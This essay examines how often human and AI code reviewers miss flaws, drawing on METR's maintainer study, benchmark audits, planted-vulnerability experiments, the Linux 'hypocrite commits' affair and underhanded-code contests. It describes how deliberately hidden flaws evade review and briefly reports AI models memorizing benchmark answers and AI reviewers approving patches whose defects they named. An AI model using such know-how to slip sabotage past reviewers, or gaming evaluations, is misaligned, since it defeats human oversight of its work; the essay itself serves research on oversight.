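The best figures come from projects where reviewers give each patch a positive score for approval or a negative one for disapproval. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, a set of cloud-computing programs, and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. In one case from Qt, one reviewer gave a patch the highest score and another gave it the lowest, arguing that its scope should be broader. They debated for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author abandoned it and did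 not contribute to the project again.

These reviewers could see the scores already given, so the figures do not show how often they would disagree if they scored independently. Some may have accepted a colleague's approval despite their doubts, which would hide disagreement. Others may have given a score only because they objected to an approval. The positive score came first in 70% of the disputed patches, which fits this second possibility.

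The projects eventually merged 71% of patches whose positive and negative review scores were equally strong. Someone who later saw only the merge would not know that a qualified reviewer had opposed the patch, or whether the author had addressed the objection.

### When the tests are wrong

Maintainers and tests can also disagree when a patch fails the tests but a maintainer would accept it. METR assumed that this never happens, and counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would refuse. It used the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problems, to check this assumption. The maintainers found that a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those problems.

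That result is reassuring but weak evidence, because METR did not choose the 31 patches at random and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. A larger audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found many more tests capable of this error. It covered 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark even if all the other problems are sound. Epoch AI, a research group that also supplied the agents' patches for METR's study, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed.

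The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool take account of certain labels in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author had chosen and that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For instance, one human patch had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, although the agent had been told about only one.

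OpenAI's and METR's figures are compatible. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are likely to have more bad tests. It also counted tests that could reject a good patch, whereas METR looked for good patches that the tests had actually rejected. A patch can also do what the problem requires and still fall short of a maintainer's standards.

Faulty tests would make METR's gap look too large, because METR would have counted some acceptable patches as refusals. But maintainers would have had to accept about 39% of the patches that failed the tests to close the corrected gap entirely, and METR's side check suggests they would have accepted far fewer.

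Tests can also be too easy. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. An AI-assisted audit of the same tasks named this fault for 4.1%. Even experts examining the tests therefore had some trouble agreeing on what was wrong with them.

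High scores on SWE-bench Verified may also partly reflect memorization. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original human patches or details of the problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training. OpenAI did not examine the models in METR's study, but those may have memorized some answers too. If so, both their test scores and their acceptance rate among maintainers would have been lower on new problems.

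### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with maintainers and newer models. Two company benchmarks come closest, but both replace the maintainer's verdict with an automated imitation.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects and reports two scores for each agent. The "basic" score counts solutions that pass all the behavioural tests. The "tasteful" score counts only those that also pass several quality checks, such as whether the patch is bloated and how well it follows the project's conventions. Two AI models do much of this grading by comparing the patch with an expert's solution, and Snorkel AI set the pass marks with help from human reviewers.

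| Model | Basic score | Tasteful score | Share of working solutions that clear the quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

The stronger models solve more of the tasks, and a larger share of their working solutions is acceptable code. More than a third of their working solutions still fail the quality checks, so the gap METR found has probably narrowed but not closed. The comparison is loose because the tasks are different and the graders are AI models, whose verdicts may differ from a maintainer's.

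FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent, gives maintainers a larger role. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects wrote tasks based on their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would make them reject a patch, and automated tests and an AI model then check for those faults.

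One task asked the agent to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the rest directly to standard error. The program's output was correct, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. An ordinary test checks the program's current behaviour, so it cannot detect this kind of fault.

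When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 later reached about 30%, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to a new version of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Lu and colleagues write that any patch which meets the maintainers' written criteria "would actually be approved". METR observed less consistency in real maintainers, who rejected a third of the merged code from their own projects. Written criteria make a benchmark repeatable by fixing one person's standards on one occasion, but another maintainer of the same project might have written different criteria.

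### Flaws that get past both

METR compared maintainers' verdicts with test results, but had no independent record of which patches were flawed. The comparison therefore provides evidence about how strict maintainers are, but very little about how many flaws they miss. About 23% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and satisfied a maintainer. The study did not examine those patches further, so its figures would be the same whether none of them had a hidden flaw or half did.

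The maintainers found functional errors that the tests had missed, but they probably didn't find them all. They read the code without being able to run the project's usual checks. They also knew that each patch had passed a set of tests, which may have made some of them less inclined to look for bugs.

The correction for noise does not help here, because it accounts for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones that they accept. In METR's example, it raises a raw merge rate of 34% to 50%. Reading that 50% as the share of patches that were good enough assumes that maintainers accepted none of the bad ones. If they accepted 10% of the bad patches and 68% of the good ones, the share of good patches would be (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or about 41%. METR uses the corrected score only to compare agents with a human baseline, which does not require knowing how often maintainers accept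 bad patches.

The maintainers rejected about 61% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human ones, so they were responding to some real difference between the two groups. But much of that difference was in code quality, and a maintainer who reliably notices clumsy code may still overlook a vulnerability.

*Merged, Not Measured* found that in most of the merged performance fixes it checked, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so neither the tests nor the merge showed that the program had become faster. FrontierCode guards against such tests by requiring the agent's own tests to fail on the original code. This shows that a test responds to the change, but not that it covers every way the change could go wrong.

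## How many ordinary flaws do reviewers miss?

Other researchers have measured how many flaws reviewers miss by putting a known flaw into a code change and counting the reviewers who report it. METR's study could not measure this. The simplest of these experiments use ordinary mistakes that a programmer might make by accident, which are presumably easier to find than flaws designed to escape review.

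### One change, two flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed one change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained a flaw that reviewers could spot from the changed lines alone. The researchers told participants they were studying ways to improve code review and did not mention security.

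Each participant saw one of two versions, chosen at random. One put text from a user straight into a database query, so an attacker could type something that changed what the query did. This is called SQL injection, and it is a textbook vulnerability. The other accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and programmers can fix both in much the same way.

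In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) reported the SQL injection. Only 14 of 66 (21%) reported the quantity flaw, although the paper's text gives 18%. The paper also describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high.

Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, included to check that participants were making an effort. It appeared only in an unusual case, and only 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it, so reviewers can miss a lot even when security isn't involved. Participants who found the bug were not detectably more or less likely to find the vulnerability.

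The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Twenty more people found their flaw, and 60 still missed it.

| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Quantity without a limit (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

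The warning may explain only some of the extra detections. No comparison group reviewed the code again without a warning, and participants had answered questions about security between the two reviews. The warning was also always true. If a project attached the same warning to every patch, and most patches were sound, reviewers would soon treat it as a general request to think about security.

### Asking for a security review

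A follow-up experiment tested that kind of request. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 150 participants into four groups. All participants reviewed the same 160-line change, which let users register for a website. They were told to assume that it had passed its tests. The change contained two vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the program could write the user's password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

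One group received no special instructions, and the researchers asked the other three to focus on security. One of those three also got a checklist of 22 questions adapted from a guide by the web-security foundation OWASP, and another got a checklist of seven questions chosen to fit this particular change.

| Group | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
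| Asked to focus on security (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with the long checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with the short checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

Simply asking for a security review raised detection of both flaws by about 40 percentage points. This is better evidence than the effect of the 2021 warning because the groups differed only by chance and by what the researchers gave them. But the researchers planted no other kinds of flaws in the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who focused on security missed ordinary bugs more often.

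The checklists made no detectable difference, even though they covered the flaws in the change. A few participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. One person with a checklist still accepted MD5, judging it "a good choice".

Reviewers who are paid to look for vulnerabilities also miss some. Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, single out a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues as the most relevant earlier work. In that experiment, 30 developers were hired to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. None of them found all seven. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the reviewers' results probably differed partly because some were quicker to report a problem.

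### From a missed flaw to the remaining risk

The diagnostic formula shows how much a clean review should reassure us. Suppose 10% of patches contain the flaw and reviewers never reject a sound patch.

| Flaw and instructions | Miss rate | Chance that an accepted patch has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, no warning | 35% | 3.7% |
| Quantity without a limit, no warning | 79% | 8.0% |
| Logged password, no instructions | 97% | 9.7% |
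| Logged password, security review | 54% | 5.6% |
| Use of MD5, no instructions | 79% | 8.0% |
| Use of MD5, security review | 39% | 4.2% |

When an ordinary reviewer approves a patch, the risk of SQL injection falls by almost two thirds, but the risk of a logged password hardly falls at all. The approval can therefore be useful evidence about one flaw in a patch and nearly worthless about another.

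These calculations assume that reviewers accept a patch if they miss the flaw and reject it if they find it. The researchers classified people's comments rather than their decisions to accept or reject. Someone who misses the vulnerability might still reject the patch for another reason, such as an ordinary bug or poor style. As with patches that expire unread, such rejections would not change the results if they happened equally often to flawed and sound patches.

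A reviewer might also notice a flaw and accept the patch anyway, which would make the true risk higher. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found many such cases among AI reviewers. At one high-effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Human reviewers may also hesitate to act on a flaw they notice. A few participants in the 2021 experiment had noticed the SQL injection in the first review but were not confident it was a real problem until the warning.

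The assumption of no wrongful rejections is also optimistic. Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues could measure false alarms, because neither included a version without a vulnerability. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) did measure them for a narrower task, in which programmers judged AI-written postconditions (logical statements of what must be true when a function finishes). The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

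If we treat these judgments as acceptances and rejections, the miss rate is 51% and the wrongful rejection rate is 26%. At these rates, acceptance lowers a 10% chance of an error only to 7.1%. The participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it didn't help identify bad judgments.

### Why people miss flaws they could recognise

Many reviewers miss vulnerabilities because they are looking for something else. This was the main reason participants gave for finding the SQL injection only after the warning, and one recalled looking mostly for "good programming practices" the first time. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners with code review experience. Only nine mentioned security when asked what kinds of issue they focused on. When the researchers brought it up, 111 said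 they always considered it.

An AI reviewer may direct human reviewers' attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

Some flaws are hard to recognise because the code does not suggest an attack. Many programmers have learned to associate a query built from user input with SQL injection. To spot the quantity flaw, they have to ask what would happen if someone entered an absurd number. People who found it often said they routinely check inputs. In eight comments, people who missed it mentioned mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, even after the researchers had told them to look for a security problem.

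Others don't know that the code is dangerous. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation among uninstructed reviewers who missed the use of MD5, and among those who never found the SQL injection. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gives similar evidence from people writing code, with or without the AI assistant Copilot. The participants knew that the researchers would assess security, but none of them wrote a fully secure solution, and most were still confident in their solutions. On one task, only five people working without Copilot and two working with it recognised that their code was insecure. Participants who missed problems in their own code would probably also have trouble seeing them in someone else's patch.

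Asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities can make them pay attention, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. It is hard to know how much inattention and ignorance each contribute, because reviewers explained their lapses only after learning what they had missed, and "I wasn't looking" is easier to admit than "I didn't know". But this simple instruction had a large effect in the 2022 experiment, which suggests that inattention is a big part of the problem.

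Reviewers may also assume that someone else is responsible for security. Three uninstructed participants in that experiment said finding the MD5 flaw was not their job, and one expected a separate security assessment. If several people approve a patch on this assumption, it may be accepted without any security review.

### Does experience help?

Years of experience do not reliably predict who will find a flaw. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, years of professional programming had no statistically detectable effect on whether reviewers found the flaw. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers were more likely to find it if they reviewed code more often or if they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code. Those who thought about vulnerabilities were also better at finding the logged password in the 2022 experiment. Edmundson and colleagues likewise found that more experience did not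 necessarily make reviewers more accurate or effective.

Skill may still matter despite these results. The experiments may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and years in a job are a crude measure of what someone knows about a particular type of flaw.

Records of real reviews suggest that familiarity with the code matters more than the number of reviews someone has done. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability in a file if they had taken part in more of its previous reviews, but less likely if they had done more reviews across the project. Paul and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including fatigue, less time for each patch, and security skills that do not improve through ordinary reviewing.

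### Which vulnerabilities get through

Paul and colleagues compared 516 Chromium OS reviews in which reviewers caught a vulnerability with 374 in which they missed one. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for security-related words and reading the results. They found the failures by tracing security bugs that developers later fixed back to the reviews that had approved the faulty code.

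We can't divide 374 by the total of 890 to get a miss rate, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. The numbers do show large differences between types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
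| Faulty coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, and more often missed those that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it. The results for unchecked input fit the 2021 experiment, in which both vulnerabilities also involved unchecked input. Some of the differences may come from the method, since the search terms used to find successful reviews included words such as "race" and "overflow" that suit certain flaws better than others.

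The pattern holds better in some projects than in others. In the Chromium browser, di Biase and colleagues examined 71 security problems that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed. Serious errors specific to the C++ programming language, such as using memory after releasing it, accounted for 11% of the caught problems and 29% of the missed ones. This surprised the researchers, because reviewers can often check for such errors by reading only a little code. Writing past the end of a memory buffer was also more common among the missed problems, whereas Chromium OS reviewers mostly caught errors involving buffer limits.

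Chromium's reviewers rarely raised security problems, even though web browsers are a frequent target for attackers. In a random sample of 1,155 reviewer comments from 2014, di Biase and colleagues found only 11 that did. This doesn't give us a miss rate, because there may have been few security problems to find.

### Would another reviewer find it?

If two reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance that both miss a given flaw is the product of their miss rates. Two reviewers like those in the 2021 experiment would both miss the SQL injection about 12% of the time and the quantity flaw 62% of the time. Two uninstructed reviewers would both miss the logged password 94% of the time. Each additional reviewer adds little chance of finding a flaw that hardly anyone looks for, and even less if the reviewers share blind spots.

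Some evidence suggests that reviewers differ in what they notice. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-generated patches. Five people assessed each patch, and all five agreed on only 62.4% of them. For the rest, a second opinion could have changed the verdict. Agreement did not prove a patch correct, because automatically generated tests later showed that several patches people had previously accepted were mislabeled.

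Studies of real projects conflict on whether extra reviewers help. Di Biase and colleagues report that 55% of the Chromium reviews that caught a security problem had more than two reviewers, which they treat as initial evidence of a benefit. But they did not report how many reviewers took part when a problem was missed, so the figure has no baseline. Reviewers may also bring in more people because they already suspect a flaw. In three cases, a reviewer called in a security expert, who then found the problem.

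Paul and colleagues found no detectable effect of the number of reviewers on how often vulnerabilities got through review in Chromium OS. Braz and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a benefit from having more reviewers, and one study of Chromium that contradicted them. This evidence is hard to interpret because projects may assign more reviewers to complicated or risky changes. The extra reviewers could then be helping even if vulnerabilities get through as often in those changes as in simpler ones with fewer reviewers.

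### Experiments with AI-written code

People who check an AI agent's work also miss many flaws. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 participants to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", meaning it passed the automated checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

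They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which tasks were included.

Self-rated skill mattered more here than years of experience did in the earlier studies. Beginners fixed about 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only seven programmers rated themselves advanced. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with better results.

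Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. More careful checking may have helped them find the defect, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it.

Participants' success rate also rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks, although practice may explain some of this. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but this effect may fade quickly once the agent's work looks good again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one in which the automated checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small.

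Operators who merge their own agent's pull requests may not think to ask for secure code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 participants wrote code with AI assistants. Like these operators, they both asked for the code and decided when it was finished. Most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, but none mentioned security in their initial requests. Only two noticed security problems on their own when the instructions had not mentioned them.

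*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) similarly found that open-source maintainers merged many AI-written security patches despite recurring weaknesses, such as injection flaws, and rejected others over minor issues.

### Are maintainers better than online participants?

Maintainers have advantages over people who review an unfamiliar program for an experiment. They know how the rest of the project works, what its users might do and which mistakes have caused trouble before. The Chromium OS results suggest that knowing the file helps. Maintainers also have to deal with the consequences of a bad patch, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes could make people more attentive.

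But the experiments were easier than real reviewing in other ways. The Java changes were short and self-contained, so participants did not have to search a large codebase to understand the flaw. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to miss vulnerabilities when a change affected more directories. Braz and colleagues also excluded people who didn't complete the review or take it seriously, whereas a real project may merge a patch that nobody has read.

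The participants were volunteers, and most people who opened the study pages did not finish. In the 2021 experiment, 472 people reached the first page and 146 provided usable results. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in code review. Most participants were working programmers rather than beginners, but the samples don't represent maintainers as a group.

The Chromium studies show that people who regularly review a project's code still approve vulnerabilities, including fairly simple ones, but we cannot tell from them whether these reviewers miss 10% or 80% of vulnerabilities. The miss rates from the experiments are therefore rough guides to what an attentive programmer might overlook, and a maintainer's rate could be higher or lower.

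The small number of flaws is as serious a limitation as the choice of participants. Almost 300 people took part in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, but they reviewed only two basic programs with four vulnerabilities in total. Recruiting more reviewers would give a more precise miss rate for SQL injection in that holiday program, but not the miss rate for the mixture of flaws that an AI agent produces in a real project.

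## What do planted flaws and underhanded-code contests show?

Someone who plants a flaw in code, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose one that reviewers will probably miss. Evidence on how reviewers cope with deliberate flaws comes mainly from planted-flaw studies and underhanded-code contests. In the studies, researchers put flaws into code, or ask volunteers to, and see whether reviewers find them. In the contests, programmers compete to write code that does something harmful while looking correct, or at worst like an honest mistake.

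Some early work involved voting machines. After the disputed 2000 US presidential election, many officials turned to machines that recorded votes only electronically. A dishonest programmer could in principle change the result of an election on such machines, and there would be no paper ballots to recount.

### A hundred marked lines

In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, had experts review Pvote, a voting program whose developers had tried to make it as secure and easy to verify as possible. For part of the review, the experts worked on a copy in which the organisers had deliberately inserted a bug. Wagner later reconstructed that copy as a public challenge and explained the original rules (*The Ka-Ping challenge*, Financial Cryptography, 2013).

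The organisers told the reviewers that a 100-line region contained at least one bug. The reviewers also had an outline of the program's design and a detailed written argument that it was secure, and they could question the organisers during the review. But they were to treat the organisers as adversaries who might lie, because the exercise imitated an attack by an insider. To save time, the organisers promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked themselves, such as how a Python feature works.

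The organisers chose a bug that wouldn't show up in the test that election officials commonly run before a vote. In that test, officials cast at least one ballot for each candidate and check the totals.

Unlike the Pvote reviewers, people who review ordinary patches don't know whether there is a bug, let alone which 100 lines contain it. If they find nothing, they normally stop and approve the patch, whereas the Pvote reviewers had a reason to keep reading because they knew that at least one bug was still there. If an expert missed the bug under these conditions, that would be strong evidence that ordinary review would miss it too, but we would learn much less about ordinary review if the expert found it.

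Wagner's post describes a carefully designed test but omits the original reviewers' results, so it gives no miss rate. The public challenge can't provide one either, because Wagner offered it as entertainment, without controlled conditions. He relied on participants not to look up the original program, since they could have found the bug by comparing the two versions.

### Students as attackers and auditors

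Rice University's Hack-a-Vote exercise does provide some detection results. In 2003, the instructors of a graduate computer security course gave their students a simple voting system, about 2,000 lines of Java. Working in pairs, the students first played developers paid by a criminal group to rig an election without getting caught. They had two weeks to add harmful code. Each pair then acted as independent auditors and had one week to examine two systems that classmates had altered. The instructors forbade comparing the code directly with the original, because that would have revealed every change at once.

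The students' hacks manipulated the vote, let people in without proper authorisation, revealed how individuals had voted, or stopped the machines from working. Two pairs of auditors examined each system. Both pairs found about two-thirds of the hacks, and both missed only one, which disabled the voting terminals. The auditors sometimes noticed suspicious code without working out what it did, as with a hack that removed a candidate from the final count.

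These proportions imply that a single pair found roughly 80% of the hacks it faced. If two pairs each find 80% and their misses are independent, both will find a given hack 64% of the time and both will miss it 4% of the time, which is close to what happened. So the pairs seem to have tended to miss different hacks, with a second audit catching most of what the first missed. But one class can't produce many hacks, so a strong overlap in what people miss could easily have gone unnoticed.

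A detection rate of 80% is higher than any that Braz and colleagues measured for ordinary vulnerabilities. It doesn't mean that deliberate flaws are easier to find, because the students had several advantages. They knew that somebody had tampered with the code, had worked on the original version themselves, and had a week to look. The code was also short, clean and well commented, and the rules prohibited drastic rewriting. Professional auditors would have had more experience and more time each day, but probably none of these advantages.

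The size of the program may matter most. The voting machine software from Diebold, a major supplier at the time, had more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had reviewed it said it would be "easy" to hide harmful code in so large a program, with a 99.9% chance that nobody would detect it. That figure is one person's guess, and neither Hack-a-Vote nor the Pvote review tested it.

### Three flawed patches for the Linux kernel

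The participants in both voting exercises expected sabotage. The maintainers of the Linux kernel did not when researchers at the University of Minnesota tested them in August 2020. The researchers submitted patches with deliberate bugs under false names, and Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wrote a paper about these "hypocrite commits". *Intentionally buggy commits for fame* (Edge, 2021), an article for the Linux news site LWN, describes the dispute that broke out in April 2021.

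Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board writing on the kernel's mailing list, reproduces a list of five messages the researchers sent under two false identities. According to LWN's explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, one was an ordinary fix that wasn't part of the experiment, and another was supposed to contain a bug but was accidentally correct. Maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, although the planted bug was not always the reason.

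Maintainers did merge the accidentally correct patch, whose author had apparently misunderstood an existing kernel function. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) therefore seems mistaken in saying that review stopped all four experimental patches, though none of the deliberate bugs got in.

The two sides drew opposite lessons. Edge reports that Lu's website said the experiment had safely "demonstrated weaknesses in the patching process" and fixed three real bugs. The Technical Advisory Board, which investigated for the kernel community, found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of Linux. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the board concluded that the invalid patches had been "caught,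 or ignored".

Neither lesson has much support. The researchers showed that people could send such patches, which nobody doubted, but they did not get one merged. Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, points out that the researchers claimed to have "measured and quantified the risks" but did not report what happened to their three submissions. He thinks reporting the outcome would have made the paper's reviewers more critical.

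The maintainers' perfect record is also weak evidence, because it covers only three patches. Maintainers who accept half of all such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight, and those who accept 63% would do so about one time in 20.

The Board's phrase "caught, or ignored" also combines two different outcomes. A maintainer who ignores a patch keeps its bug out of the kernel, but would keep out a good patch too, as happens when AI-written pull requests expire unread. If a maintainer rejects a patch for a reason other than the planted bug, its author can fix that problem and resubmit the patch with the bug still in place.

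### The ethical objection

The researchers had not asked the kernel's maintainers for permission. In an apology published that April, which *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* reproduces in part, they explained that asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout for the patches. This is a real difficulty, since the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that a warning could easily have changed the outcome.

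Many people still thought the study was unethical. Sophos' *linux team in public bust up over fake patches to introduce bugs* (2021) reports that the university's ethics board had exempted it from full review and that the researchers maintained it was not research on human beings. But they had deceived people to see how those people would react, and they admitted wasting the maintainers' time.

Readers argued about this at length in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One commenter was among the four researchers who had first complained to the organisers of the conference due to publish the paper. He argued that an experiment is unethical if it harms people who have not consented, and that wasting their time counts as harm. He allowed for rare exceptions where asking for consent would defeat the purpose of important research, but only under close supervision by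 an independent committee. Another commenter, David A. Wheeler, cited the Belmont Report, the 1979 document that underlies US rules for research with people and requires informed consent. The Menlo Report of 2012 applied its principles to research on computer systems.

Another reader thought that such comparisons trivialised real abuses in medical experiments. His employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who would click, which he found annoying but not a serious ethical breach. Someone replied that a senior person has normally authorised a phishing test and that employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems, whereas the kernel's maintainers had not agreed to anything similar.

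The reply seems right to me as a distinction between the two cases, but it also weakens the researchers' excuse.

A project's leaders could approve a test in advance without telling every reviewer. The researchers later said they had made a mistake by not finding a way to consult the community and get its permission first.

The affair also made maintainers more suspicious of strangers, which mostly hurts honest newcomers. Edge quotes the kernel developer Guenter Roeck, who told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know.

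### The patches sent in good faith

The affair's most useful evidence about code review came from patches outside the experiment. In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, sent the kernel's developers a faulty patch. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, took it for another deliberate test. Pakki said the patch was based on the output of a new bug-finding tool. The university later confirmed that he had acted in good faith but conceded that the work was poor.

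Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject the university's future patches by default and prepared to remove 190 patches they had already accepted. He set aside another 68 that were harder to remove. Some of those had already been reverted or corrected, and he called this proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong".

The Technical Advisory Board then organised a review of everything the university had contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for 435 accepted changes.

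| Result of the second review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 (80%) |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 (9%) |
| Already fixed by later changes | 25 (6%) |
| No longer relevant | 12 (3%) |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 (2%) |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 (0.2%) |

If the 25 changes that developers had already fixed were also faulty, maintainers had accepted at least 64 faulty changes, or about 15% of the total, when nobody was trying to deceive them. The Board did not count the flawed patches that maintainers had originally turned away, so this isn't a miss rate. The figure also may not apply to other contributors, since much of this work came from research on finding bugs automatically. Still, 435 changes are much better evidence of what gets into the kernel than three.

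The second review also shows that suspicion can distort experts' judgment. Kroah-Hartman knew the kernel extremely well, yet his first impression of the patches was much too harsh. Most of them were correct and would have been lost if maintainers had removed them all permanently. Reviewers who expect sabotage may find more flaws, but they may also reject more sound patches, and a study that contains only flawed code can't measure those mistaken rejections.

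Reviewing at that level also takes a lot of work. Wheeler counted 85 developers whom the Board thanked for helping with the second review. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer who commented on Edge's article, explained why maintainers can't do this routinely. To confirm that a patch fixes a real problem, a maintainer has to repeat the analysis that its author supposedly did. If everyone in the chain had to do that, he wrote, Linux would barely have got beyond version 1.2, which dates from 1995. The system relies on some trust, which contributors risk losing if they abuse it.

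### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, an engineer at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest, the best-known contest for deceptive code, in 2005. He drew on a 2004 contest run by Daniel Horn, in which entrants wrote programs that miscounted votes. Entrants to Craver's contest wrote in C, the language used for most of the Linux kernel. The contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, and Craver did not announce the 2009 winners until April 2013.

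Each year's rules set an ordinary task and a harmful goal. In 2008, the program had to black out part of an image but leave the hidden part recoverable. The 2009 program sorted airline luggage but had to send a particular bag to the wrong place. In 2015, the program had to help two fictional countries verify each other's nuclear disarmament, but sometimes report fissile material in a warhead that had none.

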